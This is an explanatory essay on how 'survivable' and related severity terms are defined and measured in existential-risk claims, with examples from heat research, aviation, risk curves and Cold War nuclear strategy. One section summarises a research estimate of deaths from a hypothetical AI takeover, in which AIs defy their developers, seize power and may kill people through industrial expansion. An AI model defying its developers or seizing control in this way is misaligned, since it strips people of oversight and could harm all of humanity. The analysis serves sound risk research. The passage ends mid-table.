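# Whether a Catastrophe Can Be Called Survivable: Defining and Measuring Severity in Claims about Existential Risk

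## What can the word "survivable" mean?

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People who study or manage such dangers have to describe how bad each would be, and in public they mostly use adjectives such as "catastrophic" and "survivable". Neither word has an agreed meaning, so two people can use the same one for outcomes that differ by billions of deaths.

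In a hypothetical disaster that kills 90 per cent of the world's eight billion people, 800 million live and the species survives. But 7.2 billion people die, and a person picked at random the day before had a one in ten chance of living. If a commentator had called the disaster survivable, the claim would have been true of humanity as a species but false for nine in ten of the people who heard it.

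### What a speaker leaves out

Nobody can check the commentator's claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify who or what survives, what counts as surviving, by when, or under what assumptions.

"Survivable" can refer to the survival of a person, a state, a civilisation or the species, and the same event can affect each differently. Suppose the 800 million survivors all live in the southern hemisphere. Every northern state has ended, but some southern states may still have working governments and power grids. If the deaths are instead spread evenly, every state keeps a tenth of its people, and it is unclear whether any of them can still run a hospital. In both cases the share killed, meaning the fraction of people alive at the start who die from the event within a stated period, is 90 per cent.

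The length of that "stated period" affects how many people count as survivors. Air accident investigators count an injury as fatal only if the person dies within thirty days, so a passenger who dies of burns on the thirty-first day is a survivor in the statistics. The cut-off makes little difference for a plane crash, but it could make an enormous difference for a disaster that ruins harvests, where 800 million people might be alive after a month and far fewer after two winters.

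In research on extreme heat, what counts as survivable depends on the person, the exposure and the criterion for survival. Many climate studies have used a single limit, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, and assumed that six hours above it would kill. (Wet-bulb temperature is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, so it reflects humidity as well as heat.) The limit also presupposed a person of average size, used to the heat, resting unclothed in the shade. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023) makes these details explicit. It considers a younger woman or a woman over 65, exposed for three or six hours, in sun or in shade, at a given humidity. She survives if her core body temperature stays below 43 °C, a level above which heat stroke is almost always fatal.

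In shade at 10 per cent humidity, the model's six-hour limit is an air temperature of 53.2 °C for the younger woman and 46.4 °C for the older one. For three hours, the older woman's limit is 48.6 °C. Under the old rule, she could have survived six hours at more than 60 °C.

Vanos and colleagues also separate survivable conditions from liveable ones, in which a person can stay active without steadily storing heat. Some conditions are survivable but not liveable. Someone who sits still in them for three hours will not die of heat stroke, but any work raises her temperature further. Another review, *How hot is too hot for people?*, adds productivity as a separate standard. The same gap exists for societies. If eight hundred million people are alive but cannot farm, they have survived in one sense, but they may not stay alive for long.

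Even the careful version covers less than its name suggests, because the model includes deaths from heat stroke but not from heart and kidney failure, which heat also causes. In the catalogue of heatwaves used in *Reclassifying lethal heat*, no lethal event passed the 35 °C wet-bulb limit, and 56.5 per cent stayed below 25 °C. All of these events were "survivable" by the old rule, which described what a healthy body at rest could endure, but a real population includes people who are ill, old or working outdoors.

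### Possible, probable and assured

A speaker who has supplied all four parts still has to say how likely survival is. Probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Survival is possible if its probability is above zero, probable if it is above one half, and assured if it is 1 or so close to 1 that nobody would plan for the alternative.

In the invented case, a randomly chosen person had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so their survival was possible but far from probable. Someone was certain to survive, because the case stipulates it. Nothing in the case settles whether the survivors' descendants would still be alive in a thousand years.

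Grammatically, "survivable" means only that survival is possible. A mountain is climbable if someone can get up it, even if most who try turn back. A person wondering whether to move house or stock a cellar wants to know her own odds, and she can't learn those from the word "survivable", even when it is accurate.

### How an accident can be survivable and kill everyone

Aviation has a technical definition of "survivable", which concerns whether survival was possible. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, uses it in *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001), a study of large US airlines. An accident is survivable if the forces that reach people through their seats and belts stay within what a human body can tolerate, and the structure around them stays intact enough to leave a space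 they can live in throughout the crash. Neither condition depends on how many people lived or whether there was smoke.

On 19 August 1980, Saudi Arabian Airlines Flight 163 left Riyadh with 301 people aboard. About seven minutes later, an alarm warned of smoke in the rear cargo hold. The crew turned back and landed normally. The captain taxied clear of the runway instead of braking hard and ordering everyone out there. He stopped 2 minutes and 40 seconds after touchdown and left the engines running for another 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Rescuers opened a door 26 minutes after the aircraft stopped and found nobody alive. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Lockheed L-1011*, toxic gases, fire, heat and lack of oxygen had killed everyone aboard, although all the doors were operable. Saudi investigators concluded in the Presidency of Civil Aviation's *Aircraft Accident Report*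 (1982) that "the accident was survivable."

The investigators' verdict rests on an unstated assumption that the captain stopped at once and the cabin crew opened the doors. This was neither callous nor careless, because investigators need to separate deaths that better seats or a faster evacuation could have prevented from deaths that nothing aboard could have prevented. The definition serves that purpose well, but it was not meant to predict how many people would survive.

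Aviation bodies also disagree about what "survivable" means. The European Transport Safety Council, whose work the NTSB summarises, called an accident survivable if no passenger died and "technically survivable" if at least one occupant lived. The FAA's *A Study into the Structural Factors Influencing the Survivability of Occupants* (2016), which the British regulator also commissioned, quotes the usual definition, based on crash forces and cabin space, but rejects it because the danger can vary greatly from seat to seat, analysts will judge the same wreck differently, and better equipment might have made an unsurvivable cabin survivable. The study instead counts an accident as survivable if anyone lived or could have lived.

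The choice of definition changes the verdict on real crashes. Here are three accidents, with each definition applied to the facts in the official records:

| Test for "survivable" | Riyadh 1980 (0 of 301 lived) | Reno 1985 (1 of 71 lived) | Romulus 1987 (1 of 155 lived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passenger dies (European Transport Safety Council) | No | No | No |
| At least one occupant lives (the Council's "technically survivable") | No | Yes | Yes |
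| Tolerable forces and intact cabin space (NTSB) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone lived or could have lived (FAA) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The crash-force test therefore classes an accident that killed everyone as survivable and one that a passenger survived as not survivable. Everyday usage differs again. When IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, published its latest safety figures, its director general, Willie Walsh, used "survivable" to describe an accident that kills nobody. He blamed rigid obstacles near runways for "likely turning otherwise survivable occurrences into fatal ones".

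### Survival rates, and what they depend on

In the NTSB's records of air accidents from 1983 to 2000, 95.7 per cent of the people aboard survived. That figure covers all 568 accidents, most of which never put anyone's life in danger. In the 26 serious accidents, which involved fire, major damage to the aircraft and at least one serious injury or death, 55.6 per cent survived. Nineteen of these met the official test for "survivable", and 76.6 per cent of the people in them survived. In the other seven, one person out of 751 survived.

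Each of those percentages is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. All of them are correct, and which one describes a passenger's chances depends on whether she takes as given an accident of any kind or a serious one. Even in a serious accident of the survivable kind, she would face, on average, nearly one chance in four of dying. Survival rates also varied widely between accidents. In 12 of the 19 survivable accidents more than 80 per cent of the occupants lived, and in two of them fewer than 20 per cent did.

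Later data are similarly lopsided. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports that everyone aboard survived in 94 per cent of all accidents over the 35 years to 2017. Among 35 serious accidents with fire, everyone survived in ten and everyone died in nine. IATA counted 51 accidents worldwide in 2025, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board.

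Claims about larger disasters also have conditions, though speakers often leave them out. "Humanity would survive a nuclear war" is about what would happen if a war occurred, while the probability that "humanity will survive this century" also depends on how likely a war is. Someone who is pessimistic about humanity surviving a nuclear war can still be optimistic about the century if she thinks war is unlikely.

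The 2025 figures also illustrate expected value, the average of a quantity over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Airlines flew 38.7 million flights that year, so the average was about one death for every 98,000 flights. Almost all flights caused no deaths, while two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for more than 77 per cent of the total. An expected number of deaths can therefore be a good estimate of the overall toll without describing any single event well. This becomes a serious problem when one possible outcome is that everybody dies.

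### Words for the size of a disaster

Severity is how badly an event harms the people or institutions it reaches. Scope is how many people, places or generations it reaches, however badly it harms them. The Riyadh fire had the greatest possible severity for those aboard, but its scope was one aircraft. A cold that spread worldwide would have immense scope and hardly any severity. The statement "It will affect billions" would be true of that cold because it describes only scope.

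Three further terms name the worst outcomes:

- Extinction is the death of every human being, whether at once or through the later dying out of a remnant.
- A global catastrophe is an event that does great damage worldwide; authors set different numerical thresholds for it.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or some other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have held.

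The invented disaster is a global catastrophe by any sensible threshold. It is not extinction, though it could still lead to it. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what the 800 million survivors and their descendants rebuild.

Specialists mix these terms up too. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, collects cases of writers who say "existential risk" when they mean extinction, or who treat it as a synonym for global catastrophic risk. It also warns against confusing the risk with the catastrophe. Its example is a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, which assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this is the chance that a pandemic creates a risk of existential catastrophe, rather than the chance that it causes one. Beard and colleagues noted both readings and ruled out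 the literal one because any global pandemic carries at least some small risk of extinction.

The two readings of "survivable" that people most often confuse are "some people will live" and "you will probably live". In the invented case, 800 million people survive, so the first reading is true, but the second is false for anyone who has no special reason to expect to be among them.

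## How do the chance of extinction and the expected number of deaths differ?

People who quantify a possible disaster usually give either the chance of extinction or the expected number of deaths. The chance of extinction concerns whether humanity continues, while the expected number of deaths concerns whether a given person lives. Knowing one isn't enough to calculate the other.

### One equation for both

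Let F stand for the share killed and q for the probability that F equals 1, meaning that everyone dies. With probability q, then, the share killed is 1. With probability 1 − q at least one person lives, and the share killed is some smaller number, which has its own average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expected share killed, written E[F]:

E[F] = q + (1 − q) × E[F given that some live]

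Suppose a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and kills 20 per cent of people on average if it doesn't. Then the expected share of people killed, E[F], is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24 per cent. With eight billion people alive at the start, that makes 1.92 billion expected deaths.

E[F] is also the chance that a randomly chosen person dies. If a disaster kills 30 per cent of people, someone picked at random beforehand has a 30 per cent chance of being among them. Since the share isn't known in advance, her overall chance is the average over all the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, which is E[F]. Safety engineers use the same relation for workplaces. *Risk Metrics*, a reference page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the expected number of deaths a year among n workers as n times one worker's annual risk. A thousand workers who each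 run an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 can expect one death every ten years on average. E[F] is an average risk, and someone who lives next to a missile silo may face a much higher one.

Suppose a forecaster gives only the expected share of people killed, E[F], as 10 per cent. If nobody dies in the outcomes that leave survivors, the whole 10 per cent must come from extinction, so the chance of extinction, q, is 10 per cent. If those outcomes kill 5 per cent of people on average, q is about 5.3 per cent. If they kill 10 per cent on average, q is zero. The chance of extinction can therefore be anything from zero up to the expected share killed.

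A low chance of extinction also doesn't imply a low expected number of deaths. A disaster could have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and otherwise kill 90 per cent of people. Humanity would then have a 99 per cent chance of surviving, while a random person's chance would be just under 10 per cent.

### Two disasters with the same expected toll

Suppose one disaster is certain to kill a random 10 per cent of the world's people, while another has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise harms nobody.

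| | Certain loss of 10 per cent | 10 per cent chance of losing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| A random person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that both members of a couple die | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0 | 90% |
| Chance of extinction | 0 | 10% |

A person who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer either option. A couple who dread being parted might choose the gamble, because the certain loss carries an 18 per cent chance that only one of them dies. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues has a strong reason to choose the certain loss.

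Economists use "catastrophe aversion" to mean preferring, of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose death toll varies less. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people judge risks to society and found more evidence against this preference than for it. However, most participants in an earlier experiment, reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, showed catastrophe aversion. That paper compares the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N with a separate 1-in-N risk of death for each person. Both options have one expected death, but in a large population the separate risks leave a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths, so catastrophe aversion favours the certain loss.

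A respectable argument supports the opposite choice. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who wants to spread risk evenly across individuals must accept gambles over the total number of deaths. But a preference about single deaths need not carry over to extinction, because extinction also prevents every later generation. Whether that loss deserves extra weight is a separate dispute.

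Even q can understate the chance that humanity ends, because it covers only deaths within the stated period. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone directly, and any surviving population has a 10 per cent chance of dying out later, the full chance of extinction is 1 per cent plus a tenth of 99 per cent, or 10.9 per cent. Dying out later would not change E[F], which covers only people alive at the start and not those who are never born.

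### An estimate for AI takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates both numbers for a single hypothetical event. In this event, AIs that flagrantly defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Every figure is conditional on the takeover happening, and Greenblatt doesn't estimate how likely that is.

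The largest danger in Greenblatt's account is industrial expansion. AIs that build on a huge scale might boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere, killing people as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to do it might be enough. Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have such a motive. If they did, he sees a 20 per cent chance that it would fail to help, for instance because they were impatient or racing one another. That leaves a chance of about 70 per cent that the motive exists and is enough.

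After some adjustments, including one for AIs that care more strongly, he estimates a 15 per cent chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds 4 per cent for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5 per cent for violence during the takeover, then rounds the total to 25 per cent.

In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The equation gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51 per cent, which he reports as "around 50%". Extinction accounts for roughly half of those expected deaths.

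His definitions are broader than the everyday ones. "Death" includes altering someone without her consent so drastically that she would consider it as bad as dying. "Extinction" can take up to 300 years, so it includes some cases in which the remaining humans die out slowly. Many people alive at the takeover might die of old age in that time, so the sum slightly overstates the toll if it counts slow extinctions as killing everyone now living.

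The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. One reader who commented on the post put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which on Greenblatt's own reasoning would make extinction the most likely result. Another, commenting on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, disputed that AIs that cared slightly would therefore give up a little. A shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than giving 1 per cent of her pantry to apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant AIs that would actually make a small sacrifice, and that he would not call a preference too weak for that "caring". The clarification is fair, but it makes the 85 per cent a stronger claim than it first appears.

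One critic of the estimate expects a much more polarised result. The critic gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, and an 8 per cent chance of something in between. Those figures are not conditional on takeover. Given a takeover, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die. The two sets of figures agree if "takeover" means the 37 per cent of cases in which more than 1 per cent die, and if the in-between cases kill half of humanity on average. The expected share killed is then 29 per cent plus half of 8 per cent, or 33 per cent, across all cases, and dividing by 37 per cent gives about 89 per cent for takeover cases.

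The critic's main reason is that people would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or have to kill everyone. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to limit the damage until something overwhelms them, after which deaths climb steeply. The critic adds that air crashes seldom kill an intermediate share of those aboard, and survival rates in the NTSB's accident records fit that pattern. But everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, while the world's eight billion people live in very different places, some much harder for an AI to reach than others.

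The two views spread probability over outcomes more similarly than their averages suggest. Greenblatt writes that the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost no one, so his 35 per cent is an average over very different outcomes rather than a prediction that about a third of humanity will die. The two disagree more about q, which Greenblatt puts at 25 per cent. The critic groups extinction with a captive remnant, so the critic's figures show only that q is at most 78 per cent. Greenblatt doubts that such differences should change what anyone does now, since people would lose control of the future in either case.

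### From a probability to a number of lives

Multiplying a cut in the chance of extinction by the world's population gives the expected number of lives saved. In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, defended research on AI safety by arguing that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is correct for a cut of 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 9.9, because a thousandth of a little over eight billion is a little over eight million. If "0.1 per cent" is instead read as a proportion of the existing risk, a 10 per cent risk would fall to 9.99 per cent, and the expected saving would be about 800,000 lives.

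Gowers's sum also assumes that everyone lives in the cases where the research prevents extinction. If those cases instead became takeovers of the kind Greenblatt describes, in which humanity survives, 35 per cent of people would still die in them, and the expected saving would drop to about 5.2 million lives. The sum leaves out later generations, and including them would make the benefit larger. It also does not address whether mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by that much, which is surely the hardest part to estimate.

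Some physicists have objected to multiplying a tiny probability by the world's population. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which some feared might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists had put the probability below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year run and called that bound safe and stringent. Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel of physicists at CERN, called the multiplication "absurd".

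Since this disaster would kill either everyone or no one, E[F] equals q, and each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance of extinction. For one person, a risk of 2 in 100 million is roughly an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which hardly anyone worries about. Across the whole population, the same risk amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought the collider would clearly never have won approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

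De Rujula was wrong to call the multiplication absurd, but the average of 120 deaths is not an outcome that could happen. It was also only an upper limit, because the physicists had bounded the risk from the fact that certain cosmic disasters had not occurred, and this evidence was consistent with zero risk. To conclude that the gamble is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, Kent had to assume that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. That is a mild form of catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich found rather little evidence that people share this aversion, though someone may still think they ought to.

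### Showing the whole range

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that multiplying probability by consequence makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent mishap. They wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" and proposed listing what could happen, how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do, then drawing the list as a curve.

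The result is an exceedance curve, which gives, for each number of deaths, the probability that at least that many people die. To draw one, an analyst sorts the scenarios by death toll and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives an example with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and the other kills 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The yearly chance of at least one death is therefore 1.1 per cent. The curve stays at that height up to 10 deaths, is at 0.1 per cent from 11 to 100 deaths, and is zero above 100.

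The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths. Here it is 10 × 0.011 plus 90 × 0.001, or 0.2 deaths a year, with each accident contributing half. As TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out, a reader couldn't tell from the 0.2 alone whether the deaths came from many small accidents or a few enormous ones.

On a curve for the whole world, the chance of extinction is the height at the right-hand end, where the number of deaths equals the population. The certain loss of 10 per cent of the population gives a curve that stays at 100 per cent up to 800 million deaths and then drops to zero. A 10 per cent chance of extinction gives a curve that stays at 10 per cent up to eight billion deaths. The areas under the two curves are equal, so the expected number of deaths is the same, but only the second curve is above zero at the right-hand end.

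*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) shows how much such curves can vary between hazards. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference how likely various disasters were before 2100, at three levels of severity. The table gives some of the median answers. Its last column gives the smallest expected number of deaths consistent with those answers, assuming today's population of eight billion and that every disaster kills only the minimum for its level.

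| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 54 million |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 170 million |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 240 million |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 400 million |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but only a hundredth as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median chance of a billion deaths was the same as the median chance of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal and left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The median for each death toll may also come from a different person, so the equal medians for AI don't show that any one participant ruled out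 a disaster with a billion deaths and some survivors.

### When the largest disasters supply most of the deaths

For some hazards, a long record of small events is a poor guide to the expected toll. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are rare but still common enough to affect the average greatly. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007), a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, examines the simplest heavy-tailed pattern, the power law, in which the chance that a disaster's severity exceeds s is k × s^(−α). Here k is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger events become rarer.

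Whether α is above or below 1 determines whether smaller or larger events contribute more expected deaths. Hanson collected published values of α for deaths, which were 1.4 for terrorist attacks, 0.58 for hurricanes, and 0.41 for both wars and earthquakes. With an exponent of 1.4, attacks a hundred times as deadly are about 630 times as rare, so they contribute fewer expected deaths than the smaller attacks. Wars a hundred times as deadly are only about 6.6 times as rare, so they contribute about fifteen times as many expected deaths as the smaller wars. If the pattern holds at the largest sizes, most expected deaths from war come from wars that would kill a large fraction of humanity.

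The expected number of deaths can be far higher than the typical toll, as a hypothetical disaster with an exponent of one half shows. Suppose it is certain to kill at least a million people, and the chance that it kills at least d people is the square root of (1 million / d), up to a limit of eight billion. There is an even chance that it kills no more than four million. The expected toll is the area under the curve that plots the chance of at least d deaths against d. The stretch up to one million deaths contributes 1 million, and the stretch from there to eight billion contributes about 177 million, for a total of about 178 million. The actual toll would be lower than that more than nine times in ten.

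The chance that everyone dies is the square root of 1/8,000, or 1.1 per cent. Multiplying this by eight billion people gives 89 million expected deaths, half of the expected total. A forecaster who left out extinction as too unlikely would halve her estimate of expected deaths but hardly change her description of the typical disaster.

Real data are seldom enough to establish the shape of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied major epidemics over 2,500 years and concluded that their death tolls are extremely heavy-tailed. The implied tail exponent is below 1, which makes the mathematical average infinite. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, concludes that nobody should normally manage such a risk by its average.

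Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a different curve, the log-normal, to the same 72 epidemics. The log-normal also has a heavy tail, but one thin enough for the average to be finite. The two curves fit the data almost equally well but diverge at the extremes, where there are hardly any data.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) calculated the final toll that the historical pattern of epidemic deaths implied for covid-19, which had then killed about a million people. A log-normal distribution gave an average of about 109 million deaths, and a power law gave an infinite average, which is impossible with a finite population. If the power law is capped at eight billion deaths and keeps the paper's fitted exponent of 0.344, the average is about 550 million deaths and the chance that everyone dies is 4.5 per cent. This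 is not a forecast for covid-19, because doctors already knew a good deal about how often the virus killed. Its official toll has since passed seven million.

A power law also needs a rule for what happens as the death toll approaches the whole population, and the chance of extinction depends almost entirely on that rule. Hanson compared a hard cut-off with a soft one. Under the hard cut-off, deaths rise with severity until nobody is left, as if everyone were about equally easy to kill. Under the soft cut-off, some people are much harder to kill than others, perhaps because they live far away or have large stores of food. A disaster just severe enough to kill everyone under the hard cut-off kills only half the population under the soft one, and a disaster ten times as severe kills 91 per cent.

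Hanson used a curve set to match deaths in war. Under the hard rule, it gave a chance of about 1 in 1,000 each year that an event would destroy humanity. Under the soft rule, it gave a chance of less than 1 in 3 million that everyone would die, and 1 in 500,000 that fewer than a hundred people would be left. Hanson assumed that a group that small would die out within a few generations, so counting only direct deaths would understate the chance of extinction by a factor of at least six. Switching from the soft rule to the hard rule raises the chance of extinction by a factor of 500.

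The choice of rule affects expected deaths much less than it affects the chance of extinction. In the invented disaster, switching from the hard rule to the soft one lowers the expected toll only from 178 million to about 140 million. The chance of extinction falls from 1.1 per cent to roughly 1 in 800,000, if we again count any group of fewer than a hundred survivors as doomed. We can't tell from historical records which rule is right, because they contain no disaster that killed most of humanity.

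## What did "survivable" mean in the argument over nuclear war?

From about 1960 to the mid-1980s, American strategists, politicians and writers argued in public over whether a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would be survivable. Some meant the survival of the American government, others that of the economy or the citizens, and others that of the human species. Many also gave numbers, so a reader can separate disagreements about what would happen from disagreements about what counted as survival.

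### Kahn's scale of disasters

By the late 1950s many Americans believed that a nuclear war would kill everyone, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought this belief kept people from thinking clearly. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that "disasters come in very different sizes" (quoted by the Hoover Institution). Kahn thought that in the early 1950s the public could hardly tell a war with 2 million deaths from one with 100 million (Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

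Kahn drew up a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which pairs numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover. The middle column, added here, gives the share of Americans killed, based on the 1960 population of about 180 million.

| American dead | Share killed | Economic recuperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 year |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 years |
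| 10 million | 6% | 5 years |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 years |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 years |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 years |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 years |

Kahn asked below the table, "Will the survivors envy the dead?" He thought they mostly would not. He expected far more human tragedy than before the war, but not enough to prevent most survivors and their descendants from living normal and happy lives. He asked the question again in 1962, in a passage of *Thinking About the Unthinkable* that is available online from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded.

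This test is stricter than counting who is alive, and it resembles the distinction heat researchers draw between survivable and liveable conditions. But it applies only to the survivors. In the row with 80 million dead, it excludes nearly half of all Americans, and a war could pass the test no matter how many people it killed, as long as the rest lived well afterwards.

Every row of Kahn's table also ends in recovery. Between 10 million and 40 million dead, doubling the deaths doubles the recovery time, and even if only 20 million Americans survive, they rebuild within a century. Kahn was optimistic partly because of how the Soviet Union recovered from the Second World War. By his account, Germany occupied territory with 40 per cent of Soviet people and industry, and the war destroyed a third of Soviet wealth, yet the country rebuilt in six years. His RAND colleague Hirshleifer (1965), in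 *Economic Recovery*, likewise expected a period of privation but found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Kahn was less sure than his table suggests. In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, he wrote that with multi-megaton weapons, even the shortest war raised the question of whether the nation would continue.

Nobody could predict which row of Kahn's table would describe an actual war. Lowry (1966), in *The Postattack Population of the United States*, simulated five attacks and varied the damage assumptions to get fifteen outcomes. Deaths ranged from 2 to 62 per cent of the population, which covers most of the table.

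Kahn had a strategic reason to care whether the United States could survive a nuclear war. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) distinguished deterring an attack on the United States from deterring extreme provocations elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe. A country needs only the ability to hit back to deter a direct attack, but to deter an invasion of an ally it has to threaten to start a nuclear war, and nobody will believe that threat if retaliation would destroy the country. In a magazine article that year, Kahn compared this position to a non-aggression treaty with the Soviets, with "almost 200,000,000 American hostages to guarantee performance." The magazine's editors summed up his remedy as being strong enough to fight a war, win it, and "recover in our economic and governmental machinery." For this purpose, a working economy and a government had to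 survive.

### Command, industry and shovels

In January 1980 the *Los Angeles Times* printed an interview with George H. W. Bush, who was seeking the Republican presidential nomination. The reporter, Robert Scheer, asked whether small differences in nuclear strength mattered when each side could wipe out the other many times over. Bush answered that they wouldn't matter if nobody could win a nuclear war, but he believed one side could.

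In an interview reprinted in Truthdig's *Classic Scheer Interviews From 'Playing President'*, Scheer asked Bush how anyone could win a nuclear war. Bush gave four conditions: command and control survives, industrial potential survives, there is "protection of a percentage of your citizens", and the country can do more damage to its opponent than it suffers. Scheer asked if he meant that 5 per cent would survive, or 2 per cent. Bush said more would survive, even if everybody fired everything they had.

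Bush's third condition sets no minimum, because any number of survivors is "a percentage". His fourth is a comparison, so a country could meet it by losing 100 million people while its enemy lost 110 million. Bush accepted these conditions as a description of how a country could win, though he wasn't recommending any of this and called the concept of a winner, which he attributed to Soviet planners, ugly. On that description, command and industry matter at least as much as the population.

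*Victory is Possible* (Gray and Payne, 1980), published that summer in *Foreign Policy*, set a more demanding standard, under which the nation had to survive as a state able to rebuild itself. Colin Gray and Keith Payne were strategists who wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet state while limiting its own losses enough to recover. They argued that attacks on Soviet weapons, together with civil defence and defences against missiles and aircraft, should keep American casualties to about 20 million. They thought no president could credibly threaten a nuclear strike likely to cause 100 million or more.

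Their figure of 20 million casualties matches the row of Kahn's table with ten years of recuperation if all the casualties are deaths. But in military usage "casualties" includes the injured, so the number of dead could be much lower.

Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official in the Reagan administration, went further in a 1981 interview with Scheer. He said people could dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile three feet of earth on top, and if there were enough shovels to go round, "everybody's going to make it." He thought the country could recover fully from an all-out war in two to four years. Scheer took the title of his 1982 book, *With Enough Shovels*, from the shovel remark.

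Unlike Bush, Jones meant that nearly all citizens would survive, which is how an ordinary listener would understand "survivable", and that the economy would fully recover. He was also much more optimistic than Kahn, whose table pairs recovery within four years with fewer than 10 million dead. Jones's claim therefore depended on how well improvised shelters would work in an all-out attack.

Critics often disputed both the facts about survival and the standard for judging it. Beres (1983), in *Victory Is Not Possible*, called it an error to think "we can actually survive such a war", and pointed to medical evidence about the deaths, injuries and disease that would follow. Beres also argued that a war ought to bring some benefit afterwards and that a nuclear war would bring none. This objection would hold even if Gray and Payne were right about the casualties. According to Harvard International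 Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy*, most Western analysts shared it, believing that a nuclear war would destroy the values for which a country fought it.

### The study that declined to predict recovery

Congress already had a detailed study of what a nuclear war would do to civilians. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had requested it from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. The study, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), describes what each of four increasingly large attacks would do to the United States and the Soviet Union.

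| Attack | Early deaths in the country attacked | OTA's view of the aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million | Many of the injured die; the centre is difficult to rebuild |
| Oil refineries, hit by ten missiles or bombers | US about 5 million; USSR about 1 million | Recovery possible, but economic damage could be immense |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | US up to 11%, or 20 million; USSR up to 5%, or more than 10 million | "Might be endurable" |
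| Military and economic targets, using much of the arsenal | US 35–77%, or 70–160 million; USSR 20–40% | Impossible to say whether the economy would recover |

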